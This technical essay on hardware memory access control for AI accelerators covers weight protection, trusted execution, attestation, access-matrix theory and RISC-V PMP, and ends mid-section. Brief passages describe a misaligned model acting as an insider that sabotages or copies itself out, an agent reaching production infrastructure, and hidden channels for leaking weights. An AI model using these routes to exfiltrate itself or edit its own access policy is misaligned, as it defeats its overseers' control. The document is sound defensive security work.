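# Hardware access control for AI training and inference: fixed enforcement and the separation of policy owner from controlled system

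## AI assets, the parties around them, and how memory access is controlled

Hardware access control consists of circuits in a computer that restrict which programs, devices or people can read or change each region of memory. Server processors and many of the chips that train and run AI models have these circuits. An AI chip's memory holds the model and the data passing through it, so anyone who can read that memory can copy the model, and anyone who can write to it can change what the model does.

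A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. Training adjusts the weights by running examples through the model and correcting its errors. Inference runs the finished model on a user's request. Both are done on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, of which the graphics processor (GPU) is the best known. An accelerator sits in a host, an ordinary server with its own processor and operating system, and software on the host sends work to the accelerator.

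Encryption deals with part of the problem. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a network) and in use, and treats protection of the first two as common practice. Data in use is harder to protect because Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for AI inference. The weights therefore lie unencrypted in or next to the chip while it multiplies them by the inputs, and access control has to keep intruders away from them.

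Engineers disagree about whether fixed circuits or updatable software should control memory access, and about who should set the rules. The answers depend a good deal on what is in the memory and who is near it.

### What there is to steal or alter

The conference paper *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) surveys 51 designs for protecting accelerators and lists what such a design must cover: input and output data, model parameters, the task's code, page tables (the maps a chip uses to find data in memory) and other bookkeeping data. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, adds the research software that would help a rival build a comparable model.

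Neither list ranks theft against alteration for each item, so the ranking in the table is a judgement based on what an attacker could do with each asset.

| Asset | What it is | Greater worry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, in training or inference | The numbers that make up the model | Theft | A copy works at once, and the owner still has the original, so nothing looks wrong |
| Gradients (training) | The direction and size of the next change to each weight | Alteration | A forged gradient writes the attacker's change into the model; a stolen one goes stale within a step |
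| Optimiser state (training) | Running averages that scale each change | Alteration | It has little value without the weights, but errors in it spoil later steps |
| Training data | The examples the model learns from | Depends on the source | Private records invite theft; data from the open web invites tampering |
| Chip programs | The code that the accelerator executes | Alteration | A changed program can copy out everything it touches |
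| Prompts (inference) | What users send to the model | Theft | They can contain medical, legal or commercial secrets |
| Cached intermediate values (inference) | Results the system keeps from earlier in a conversation to save recomputing them | Theft | They derive from the prompt and can reveal it |
| Outputs (inference) | The model's answers | Theft, in most uses | They are as private as the prompts, and a rival can train an imitation on them |
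| Page tables and buffer addresses | Records of where each piece of data sits | Alteration | A changed entry points the chip at the wrong data |

The literature differs on whether to emphasise the confidentiality of training data or its integrity. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) calls the confidentiality of training sets "non-negotiable", though it also warns of attackers who inject malicious examples. Thiergart and colleagues worry more about injected examples. Their draft would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but they concede that reliably detecting poisoned data is an unsolved research problem. Memory protection does little to help, because it can establish that an authorised program wrote the data but not whether the data was sound when it arrived.

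Two other rows need a qualification. Altering weights is discussed less often than stealing them, but an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in a model may do more harm than one who copies it. Changing a model's output is worse than leaking it when another program acts on that output, for instance by running code the model has written.

### The parties

In a paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic name three parties to an inference service. The model owner wants the weights and the model's design hidden from the other two. The data owner, usually the customer, wants prompts and answers hidden from the other two. The service provider, typically a cloud operator, wants to be able to assure both owners that it cannot see any of these assets. The paper also suggests that the owner of a model with dangerous abilities may want to lock even itself out of the weights, starting from the first stage of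 training.

The host administrator has the highest ordinary rights on the server. Protection has to work the same way whether this is an employee of the cloud operator or an intruder with that employee's password. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running models on rented machines, the platform operator is responsible for keeping the service available and starting it correctly, but has no access to unencrypted weights, keys or the running program's memory. The operator can still switch the machine off. NVIDIA excludes that kind of harm from its protection, whereas Thiergart and colleagues count availability among their objectives.

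Other tenants are customers whose programs share the server or the accelerator. According to Wang and colleagues, the simplest attack for such a tenant is to run a hostile job next to the victim's and try to observe it, or change the page tables to read its memory directly.

Another party is the chip maker, which designs the checks, builds secret keys into the silicon and signs the code that runs the chip's internal controllers. NVIDIA's table of who is trusted with what lists seven parties but omits the chip maker, although every entry depends on it. Thiergart and colleagues, by contrast, note that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other mechanism.

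The newest party is code that an AI system has written and launched on the cluster that stores its weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, or that an attacker has subverted) as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Their draft places experiments that models write and run in confined environments with limited rights, away from the machines that can access the most sensitive weights. It leaves further measures against misaligned AI to later versions. The concern has some practical basis, because *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a design for a hardware gate in front of an accelerator, cites a recent incident in which an autonomous AI agent gained access to production machine-learning infrastructure.

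### How a computer limits access to memory

A processor runs each program at a privilege level, which determines what the program may do to the machine. Applications run at the lowest level, and the core of the operating system, the kernel, runs above them. Where a hypervisor divides one server into several virtual machines, it runs above their kernels, and on many processors a small monitor runs above that. Software at a higher level can normally read and reconfigure whatever runs below it. This is a problem for cloud customers, whose programs run beneath the operator's software.

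Each program uses its own private memory addresses, which a hardware unit called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical locations by looking them up in a page table. The table covers memory in blocks, commonly of 4 kilobytes, and each entry also records whether the program may read, write or execute the block. A program cannot reach a block that has no entry in its table, so whoever writes the page tables decides which memory each program can reach. A hypervisor keeps a second set of tables, which limits the memory that each virtual machine's operating system can give to its programs.

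Direct memory access (DMA) lets an accelerator, disk controller or network card read and write host memory without the processor handling each transfer, so these accesses bypass the processor's page tables. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that translates and checks the addresses devices use, much as the MMU does for programs. Host software controls a device by writing to its registers, which are small control slots on the device, to start a job or change a setting.

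Firmware is low-level code, stored in a device, that runs the device's internal controllers. Manufacturers can usually update it, which helps with repairs but also gives attackers a way to change it. In the architecture of Thiergart and colleagues, firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who replaces it can turn them off, including memory isolation. The accelerator therefore accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Hardware designers also use lock bits, which freeze a setting until the chip resets, so that code running later cannot undo what the start-up code chose.

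The root of trust is a hardware component that uses a built-in key to verify the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware verifies the next piece, and so on up the chain.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operating system and hypervisor cannot read or change, even though they run at higher privilege. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) defines it by its assurance of data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the usual form, in which the program works on unencrypted data inside the TEE and the hardware encrypts the data again on its way out to main memory. The code is typically readable, at least at first, because the processor needs it unencrypted to begin executing. Many writers call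 a TEE an enclave, but ANSSI cautions that the word can also mean a physically separate component with its own processor and memory. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a "Weight Enclave" is an isolated group of machines within one building.

NVIDIA lists physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and similar traces, among the threats its TEE protection does not cover. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that existing TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Designers try to keep it small because a fault in any component can defeat the protection.

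Attestation lets an outsider check what code a chip is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the root of trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, names three roles: an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it against a policy, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. A model owner might send the decryption key for its weights only after deciding to trust the machine. A valid attestation shows that the expected code is running, but that code can still be faulty or malicious. Of the 44 accelerator devices in the designs Wang and colleagues surveyed, 34 had no attestation.

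### One batch, from storage to chip and back

A batch is a group of examples or requests that an accelerator processes together. It starts on disk, where a careful owner keeps it encrypted, so access at this stage depends on the key. A key management service, which holds encryption keys and handles requests to use them, can refuse to decrypt unless the request includes valid attestation from a TEE.

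Software on the host then decrypts the batch into host memory. Wang and colleagues point out that if this is ordinary memory, a compromised operating system or hypervisor can read the batch, replace it, or direct a device to do either by DMA. Page tables and the IOMMU check these accesses but don't stop them, because the attacker controls the software that fills in the tables. Keeping the batch in a TEE prevents that software from accessing it.

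Next the driver, the host program that operates the accelerator, specifies where the inputs and weights are, where the result should go, and how large each of them is. On the small accelerator El-Hadedy used, one matrix multiplication takes twelve register writes, and changing just one can send the result to the wrong buffer or make the chip read beyond the intended data. Wang and colleagues add that hostile host software can reorder, repeat or drop jobs, or give a TEE a false address so that it guards the wrong memory region. These commands can be checked on the connecting bus or in the accelerator's controller.

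The batch now crosses the bus, usually a PCIe link, and where the accelerator fetches it by DMA the IOMMU checks the transfer at the host's end. A filter on the bus can check it again. Someone with physical access can read or replay the traffic unless both ends encrypt it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to arrange that:

- Only the accelerator can obtain the key. The host passes along data it cannot read, and its software needs no TEE.
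- A TEE on the host decrypts the batch, encrypts it afresh for the accelerator and sends it over. This takes two TEEs, and adds the host's processor to the trusted computing base.

When the batch arrives, the accelerator decrypts it into its own memory. Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to cut off the host's access before it decrypts anything, and to restore that access only after it has encrypted the results. The accelerator's MMU isolates one tenant's job from another's. The network card's access must also be closed off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that the card can use DMA to read the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which holds weights and gradients during training.

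Researchers disagree about whether that memory also needs protection against someone with a probe. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips packaged with the processor. Wang and colleagues rate the physical threat to it as minimal even without encryption, while Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted, including in accelerator memory. They probably disagree because they have different adversaries in mind. The draft standard assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

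In training, the accelerators then exchange gradients over links between chips, which the draft standard would also encrypt. Results return to host memory by the same route and face the same exposures. On the way back, an attacker can also substitute an old result for the new one.

Designers rarely rely on a single check along this path. Of the 34 designs for separate, cloud-style accelerators in Wang and colleagues' survey, 26 put a check on the accelerator side and only one put it in the host's firmware, largely because cloud firmware is not open to modification. In phones and other small devices, where the processor and accelerator share a chip, 11 of 17 designs used firmware. These counts cover published designs, most of them academic prototypes, so they are weak evidence of what data centres run.

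### Who sets the rule, and who must obey it

The effectiveness of an access check depends on the arrangement around it, which four terms describe. The policy owner is the party or component that decides who may do what to an asset, and can change that decision. The controlled target is the program, device or machine that the policy restricts. The enforcement point is where the system checks each access and allows or refuses it. Privilege separation means that the controlled target cannot change the policy or the check that restricts it.

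The IOMMU shows why the enforcement point, policy owner and controlled target need to be distinguished. Its enforcement point is hardware, but its policy owner, as El-Hadedy notes, is the operating system, which configures it. This works well when the controlled target is a faulty network card. When the threat is the operating system itself, there is no privilege separation, because the operating system controls the policy meant to restrict it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues addresses this case by giving the accelerator control over its own memory policy, which the host cannot override even with full privileges.

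Policy can also fail even when enforcement works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner who keeps encrypted weights and their key with the same cloud provider. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the key policy to gain decryption rights, and the key service then correctly follows the new policy. Running the key service on the owner's machine removes that risk, but the owner must then build and defend the service. NVIDIA's guide assigns key release to an authority that by default has no administrative rights over the host. This stops a host administrator from releasing the keys, though NVIDIA acknowledges that a compromised administrator at the key authority would defeat the protection.

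Non-malleable enforcement is a stronger property, meaning that nothing the policy restrains can alter the checking logic or the policy in force. The term has no settled definition in the literature on AI hardware, though El-Hadedy comes close in calling for a check in "hardware that software cannot change". The property is defined relative to a target, the system the policy restrains, so a policy owner may still be able to change the rules. Fixed circuits do not guarantee it, and the IOMMU is one example. A fixed rule in firmware also lacks it if the target can install new firmware.

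Cryptographers use "non-malleable" in a different sense. An encryption scheme is non-malleable if an attacker who sees an encrypted message cannot turn it into another valid one whose content relates to the original in a known way. El-Hadedy's gate depends on both properties. A separate authority encrypts and authenticates each approved job, so the host's software cannot alter a job without the gate detecting it, which is the cryptographic property. The other property is that the software cannot alter the gate itself. The gate is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, and a reset clears its key, the lock on that key and its record of past jobs. Software that could reset or reconfigure the chip could load its own key. El-Hadedy requires the surrounding platform to prevent this, and the gate does not enforce this itself.

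## The case from theory for fixed hardware and a separate policy owner

Much of the theory of access control dates from the 1970s, when many people shared one large computer and one user's program could read or destroy another's files. Researchers working on this problem made a strong case for separating whoever sets a rule from the system it restrains. They gave much less support to fixed circuits, and the case for them needs extra premises, some of them shaky.

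### The access matrix and the reference monitor

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) reduced the many protection schemes of its day to one table, the access matrix. Each row is a domain, a setting in which a program runs with particular powers. Each column is an object that needs protection, such as a file or another program. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object, such as "read" or "write".

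Some entries control changes to the matrix itself. A domain with "owner" access to an object can add any entry to that object's column, and a domain with "control" over another domain can remove entries from its row. An entry may also carry a copy flag, which lets its holder pass the same access on. Lampson noticed that under these rules a domain cannot stop a subordinate program from cooperating with an independent third program, for example to cheat on a test. To close this gap, he suggested requiring a further permission over the recipient before anyone could add entries to the recipient's row.

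The matrix is useful only if the system can identify which domain is making each request, so in Lampson's design the system attaches the sender's identity to each message, and the sender cannot forge it. Inside an AI server, a network card that could pass off its requests as the accelerator's would likewise gain every right in the accelerator's row.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, brought in a deliberate attacker. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them was malicious and could run any program. Their main requirement was to limit each program to the references "authorized (by an external authority)" for its user. That phrase already places the policy owner outside the controlled target. The panel called its central idea the reference monitor, a check on every reference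 that any program makes to a program, data or a device. A mechanism that implements it must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference. Any program for which designers suspend the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel's example of failure was a commercial computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory. This check was sound, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. The operating system was not an adequate checking mechanism either. With its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse fully, and penetration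 tests had already broken it.

None of this is an argument for circuits that nobody can change. Lampson held that it makes no difference to his model whether hardware or software enforces the matrix. Anderson did call for hardware, but mainly for efficiency. He thought a software check might be enough for a system that only answers database queries, but that a general-purpose machine would need hardware.

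### Two keys or two processes

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, reasoning that no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. They presented the principles as warnings that a design needs a closer look, not as rules that every good design obeys.

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple enough to inspect.
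- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule permits it.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance.
- **Open design:** rely on secret keys, and let anyone study the mechanism.
- **Separation of privilege:** require two keys where feasible.
- **Least privilege:** give each program and user only the rights the work needs.
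- **Least common mechanism:** share as little machinery between users as possible, because shared machinery can carry information from one to another.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make the protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

Saltzer and Schroeder use "separation of privilege" to mean requiring two keys, as with a bank's safe-deposit box or a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the command. When different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident or breach of trust exposes what the mechanism protects. Later writers use the similar term "privilege separation" to mean something different.

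*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) uses "privilege separation" to mean splitting one program into two processes. A small privileged process, the monitor, keeps the special rights. A larger unprivileged process handles all network input and must request each privileged operation from the monitor, which validates the request first. An attacker who exploits a bug in the larger process gains none of the monitor's rights. The paper applies the method to OpenSSH, a remote-login service whose documentation now describes the split as mandatory.

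Neither requiring two keys nor running a separate monitor process by itself prevents a controlled target from changing its own policy. Two keys stored on one host offer no protection from an operating system that can read both. A monitor process protects its secrets from the unprivileged process beside it, but not from an administrator who controls the whole machine. For an AI server, it matters which parties can write to the policy, and an access matrix shows this.

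### A training job and an inference service as matrices

The matrices below show a reasonable policy for an AI server whose operator should not see the model. The job's code is the program running on the accelerator. The host system is the server's operating system, hypervisor and driver. The operator is the staff who run the server. The policy owner might be the model's owner or a separate authority acting for it. "Relay" means moving encrypted or signed copies without being able to read or alter them undetected. "Append" means adding records without changing old ones.

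For a training job:

| | Weights | Training data | Chip programs | Logs | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job's code | read, write | read | execute | append | none |
| Host system | relay | relay | relay | append | none |
| Operator | none | none | none | read | none |
| Policy owner | none | none | approve | read | read, write |

For an inference service:

| | Weights | Prompts and answers | Chip programs | Logs | Policy |
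|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job's code | read | read, write | execute | append | none |
| Host system | relay | relay | relay | append | none |
| Operator | none | none | none | read | none |
| Policy owner | none | none | approve | read | read, write |

Only the top row differs. Training code has to write the weights, so the matrix can protect them from everyone else but not from bad training code. Inference code has no reason to write them, and removing that right stops a compromised inference program from planting a hidden behaviour in the model.

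Suppose now that the inference code can also write to the policy, perhaps because the page tables sit in memory that it can reach. A malicious software library inside that code could proceed as follows:

1. It adds "write" to its own cell in the weights column.
2. It changes the weights.
3. It deletes the new entry, so that the matrix looks as it did before.

A host system that can change the policy could replace its "relay" entries with "read", copy the weights and the training data, and then restore the old entries. Every check would give the correct answer for the policy in force at that moment. The IOMMU's weakness against a hostile operating system, described earlier, is a real example of this failure.

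The policy column therefore has to include everything the enforcement point relies on, such as page tables, buffer addresses, keys and the labels that identify each requester. The chip-programs column needs similar care, because a host that could rewrite an approved program would gain all the rights in the job's row without changing the policy.

Saltzer and Schroeder worked through the same problem for a single processor. A descriptor register holds the start and length of the memory that the running program may use, and hardware compares every address with it. The check would be useless if any program could load the register, so the processor has a privileged state bit, and only a program running with that bit on can load it. The hardware lets a user program switch the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point. The supervisor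 keeps its table of permitted values in its own memory, which the same register check protects.

The policy owner's entry under weights is currently "none", but the policy owner can edit the policy and grant itself "read". Requiring signatures from two organisations for any new entry in the weights column prevents either one from granting access alone.

### Predicting who can gain a right

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general difficulty by asking whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Checking O'Hara's entry in the file's access rules does not answer the question, because O'Hara may be able to change those rules, or change the rule about who may change them, and so on upward.

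Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical problem. Their model has a finite set of rights, a matrix whose rows are subjects and whose columns are objects, and a finite set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of operations. The six kinds of operation are entering a right into a cell, deleting a right from a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. A typical command tests whether one subject owns a file and, if so, enters "read" for that file in another subject's row.

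A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands ends in a leak of that right. Owners routinely grant rights to others, so the test is meaningful only after removing trusted subjects from the matrix. It then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread a right among themselves.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a right can leak. Their proof makes an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Each subject holds a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell, and the subject at the machine's current position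 holds another right that stands for the machine's current state. Commands imitate the machine's moves and create a new subject when the machine reaches unused tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can tell whether the right will leak.

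An algorithm can answer the question when every command performs only one operation. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest route to a leak then has a maximum length, so a computer can search all the routes up to that length. With *g* rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects, counting subjects as objects, they put the maximum at *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 commands. Each matrix above uses six rights and has four subjects and nine objects, so its maximum is 6 × 5 × 10 + 1 = 301 commands.

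Tripunitara and Li (2013), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that that derivation mistakenly ignores commands that delete rights, although deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Their corrected proof still shows that the one-operation case is decidable. They also proposed a more natural definition, under which a leak requires a right to appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, and showed that the general question is still undecidable.

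Other restrictions help less than one might hope. Real computers have finite memory, which limits the number of subjects and objects, but Harrison and colleagues showed that deciding whether a system is secure probably takes exponential time even if the system has no create commands. One-operation systems are too simple to be realistic. Some designs do better. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 whose security a computer can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

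The theorem gives limited support for a separate policy owner. In both matrices above, if the policy owner is removed as a trusted subject, no remaining subject can enter a right anywhere. No sequence of actions can then produce a leak, and a reader can tell from the policy's present state what it will allow later. If the job or the host can edit the policy, someone has to prove that the system's particular commands are safe. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their result leaves such proofs possible for individual systems. They also regarded the choice between hardware and software as immaterial to the model, so any preference for hardware has to come from how real machines fail.

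### The argument for circuits, premise by premise

Put together, the case for fixed hardware with a separate policy owner runs like this:

1. A check protects an asset only if it runs on every access and nothing it restrains can alter the check or its policy.
2. On an AI server the host's software, and sometimes the job itself, may be hostile.
3. Hostile software can alter any check that runs at or below its own privilege level.
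4. Whoever controls the update route can alter a check that runs in firmware.
5. No software can alter a circuit after manufacture.
6. Policies have to change, so someone must have the power to change them.

Conclusion: the check belongs in fixed circuits, and the power to change its policy belongs to neither the host nor the job.

The first premise combines two of the reference monitor's requirements, and it is hard to reject without giving up on access control. The premise that the host is hostile is an assumption about the attacker. A laboratory that trusts its administrators and runs only its own code may reasonably drop that assumption, and then much of the argument no longer applies.

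The claim about privilege levels is accurate, but it rules out only checks inside the host's ordinary operating system, where most such checks run. If the processor works as designed, a small monitor with more privilege than the operating system's kernel, or a program inside a TEE, is protected from the kernel.

The firmware premise is weaker still. If the accelerator accepts only updates signed by a party the host does not control, the host cannot alter the firmware, which satisfies the opening premise with respect to the host. The remaining dangers are a stolen signing key, a dishonest signer and a mistake in the code that verifies signatures. Later attack studies show that these dangers are serious, but how much riskier they make firmware than circuits depends on the device, so they do not justify a blanket rule against firmware.

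Software cannot rewire a finished chip, but it can often write the registers and tables that the chip reads, and on an FPGA it may be able to reconfigure the circuits themselves. Anderson limited the reference monitor to machines with working hardware, physical security, protected communications and reliable identification of users, none of which a fixed circuit provides. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that an attacker facing a mechanism that is logically impossible to defeat can wait for a hardware failure or search for an error in how someone built it. They warned that concentrating on such mechanisms "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole".

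The list also leaves out Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the mechanism completely, which hardware does not guarantee. A circuit that compares each address with a lower and an upper limit is simple enough to check exhaustively, but a large memory controller with many modes may be as hard to understand as an operating system. The argument works for a small circuit with few modes and weakens as designers add features.

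The argument for a separate policy owner depends only on the premises about tampering, hostile software and changing policies, so it would hold even if every check ran in software. An engineer can doubt the advantages of fixed circuits and still insist that the host and the job should have no control over the policy.

### From fuses to ordinary software

Some forms of enforcement are easier to change than others. The most rigid form stores the policy in fuses, tiny links on a chip that the manufacturer burns permanently. The grades in the table apply when the attacker is the host or the job.

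| Grade | What can change after manufacture | What the attacker would need | Cost to the policy owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in fuses, check in circuits | Nothing | Physical alteration of the chip, or a fault in its design | A mistake or a new need means a new chip |
| Policy in lockable registers, check in circuits | The policy, once after each reset | Control of the start-up code, or a way to lift the lock | Each change of policy needs a reset |
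| Check or policy in updatable firmware | Both, through an update | The signing key, or a flaw in the firmware or its signature check | Reliance on whoever signs updates |
| Check or policy in ordinary software | Both, at any time | A privilege level at or above the check's | Little at first, but the policy binds only well-behaved software |

Published chip specifications define lock bits for the registers, with different rules for what a reset clears. A design's most changeable part determines its grade, so the IOMMU ranks with ordinary software against a hostile operating system. Likewise, a lock that firmware sets at start-up is only as trustworthy as that firmware.

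### What fixed circuits make harder

Circuits cannot be patched, so the owner of a data centre may have to live with a flaw until the chips wear out, whereas a software supplier can ship a correction in days. Fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, reduce the problem. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that an error in such a mechanism tends to cause a refusal, which users soon notice, while an error in a mechanism that lists prohibitions tends to allow access unnoticed. Designers can also let firmware restrict the access that the circuits allow, but not expand it. A later update could then block an access that the circuits wrongly permit, as long as the firmware checks that access. The repair would be only as strong as the firmware, and no update could restore an access that the circuits wrongly refuse.

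Changing the policy between jobs is easier. An accelerator that trains a model in the morning and serves it in the afternoon must lose write access to the weights between the two jobs. With lockable registers, trusted start-up code can load the afternoon's policy after a reset and lock it before any customer's code runs. This works for a chip that one customer uses at a time, but it works poorly when several tenants share the chip and start and finish at different times, because a reset for one interrupts the others.

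A locked policy also makes it hard to withdraw access in the middle of a job, because the only way to revoke any of it may be to stop the whole job. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that when an owner revokes access to a file in use, letting the user finish may expose the data, but stopping the user immediately may ruin the work.

Fixing a schedule of policies in advance would solve part of the problem. In the design by Provos and colleagues, the monitor accepts one set of requests before a user logs in and another set afterwards, and it terminates if it receives a request outside the permitted set. An accelerator could hold a similar fixed schedule for the steps that the draft SL5 standard requires, from cutting off the host to letting it back in. The policy would change from stage to stage without anyone being able to edit it.

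Attackers will target any remaining route for changing the policy. Provos and colleagues recognised the same danger in their own design, where an intruder who has taken over the unprivileged process will try to exploit the interface to the monitor. They kept that interface narrow. For example, the unprivileged process can request a signature but cannot obtain the signing key. A policy owner's interface could be similarly restricted to a few commands that each make one kind of change, with two keys required for any command that widens access.

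Saltzer and Schroeder defined hierarchical control as a scheme in which another authorisation governs the record of each authorisation. Such a hierarchy has a top, so even with fixed hardware and a separate policy owner, someone at the model's owner or the chip maker has the final authority to approve a change. Separation keeps that person away from the machines that run untrusted code, which gives attackers fewer ways to reach that authority. But one policy service may govern thousands of accelerators, so an attacker who takes control of it gains far more than one who breaks into a single host.

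### Programs that leak what they may read

Even a perfect check would not stop a program from leaking data that it is allowed to read. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. In his example, a customer gives data to a service that somebody else wrote, and the service could secretly pass the data to its owner. Wrong results would at least give the customer some evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

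In both matrices the job's code can read the weights and append to the logs, and the operator can read the logs. A dishonest job can therefore copy pieces of the weights into the logs without breaking any rule. In the inference service it can also hide them in the answers, which have to leave the machine. Other routes need no writable object. *A note on the confinement problem* (2022), a later summary of Lampson's paper of the same name, lists several. On a system that prevents a file from being open for reading and writing at once, a program that can only read a file can signal by opening and closing it while another program tests whether it can write to it. A program can also vary its processor use in a pattern that another program on the same machine can detect from changes in its own speed.

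One remedy is to make restrictions follow the information. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system called ADEPT that recorded the secrecy level of every input a program used and labelled its output with the highest. This rule would suit a training job, whose output is a new set of weights that should stay secret anyway. It would not work for inference, because every answer depends on the weights and would inherit their label, so no customer could receive it. Somebody would have to permit the release of answers, which could then leak information about the weights again.

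Limiting the rate of a leak is more practical, and how much it helps depends on the size of the secret. Suppose a hidden channel carries 100 bytes per second and each weight takes one byte. A trillion-weight model would then take more than 300 years to leak through one machine, though ten thousand machines, each sending a different part, could finish in under two weeks. A 10,000-byte prompt would take 100 seconds. The 32-byte key that decrypts the weights would take a third of a second, and an intruder who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need nothing else. The key should therefore have its own column in the matrix, with no entry for the job's code, so that only the chip's decryption circuit can use it.

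## What published hardware specifications can express

A chip can enforce an access matrix only if some circuit stores the entries and compares each memory request with them. Five published mechanisms do this for parts of an AI server, but none stores the whole matrix. RISC-V, a processor architecture with openly published specifications, has PMP for processor cores and IOPMP for devices. Arm, which designs processors that other companies build into their chips, has the TrustZone address space controller (TZASC) and the newer granule protection checks (GPC). The fifth, TDISP, is part of the PCIe standard and secures the connection between a host and a device such as an accelerator.

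### PMP: rules inside each processor core

Physical memory protection (PMP) is an optional unit in a RISC-V core. RISC-V software runs in user mode (applications), supervisor mode (the operating system) or machine mode (firmware), in order of increasing privilege. RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13* allows up to 64 PMP entries per core. Each entry has an address register that defines a range of physical memory and an 8-bit configuration register with separate bits for read, write and execute permission.

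When the operating system tries to read a weight, the core translates the address and compares the physical location with its PMP entries. The lowest-numbered entry that matches any byte of the request determines the outcome. If that entry doesn't cover every byte, the read fails regardless of the rights the entry grants. If it does, the core checks the entry's read bit. If no entry matches, the read fails. Because the comparison uses physical addresses, a hostile operating system cannot bypass this check by rewriting its own page tables.

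Only machine mode can write the entries, and by default they do not restrict machine mode. Once firmware sets an entry's lock bit, the core ignores writes to that entry until the core resets, and it enforces the entry's rule on machine mode too. A locked entry is therefore non-malleable in the sense defined earlier, even to the firmware that wrote it. After a reset, the start-up code can choose new rules.

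With the original lock, firmware could not write a rule that let the operating system use a memory region but kept machine mode out of it. This helps an attacker who plants code in ordinary memory and tricks the firmware into running it. RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements for memory access and execution prevention* fixes the problem with a setting that separates machine mode's regions from those of other modes. A second setting denies machine mode access by default. Once on, both settings stay on until a reset.

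The extension also adds a bit called Rule Locking Bypass, which makes locked entries editable while the machine starts up. RISC-V International warns that editable rules give "a false sense of security", because a few malicious instructions can remove them. It advises manufacturers who don't need the bit to wire it permanently off. If the bit is off when firmware locks its first entry, it stays off until the next reset.

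*RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (Du and Yang, 2026), which RISC-V International ratified in August 2026, describes a mechanism that lets an operating system restrict its applications' memory access on small chips that have no page tables. Machine mode can also set and lock entries that confine the operating system, so the policy owner is separate from the controlled target. SPMP will be of little use in AI servers, because their operating systems depend on page tables, and SPMP cannot operate while those are in use.

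PMP checks only the memory accesses of the core it sits in, so DMA requests from an accelerator or network card bypass it. Cunha, Martins and colleagues (2026) point out in *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* that an ordinary program can exploit this by telling a DMA engine to fetch memory the program isn't allowed to read.

### IOPMP: rules for devices

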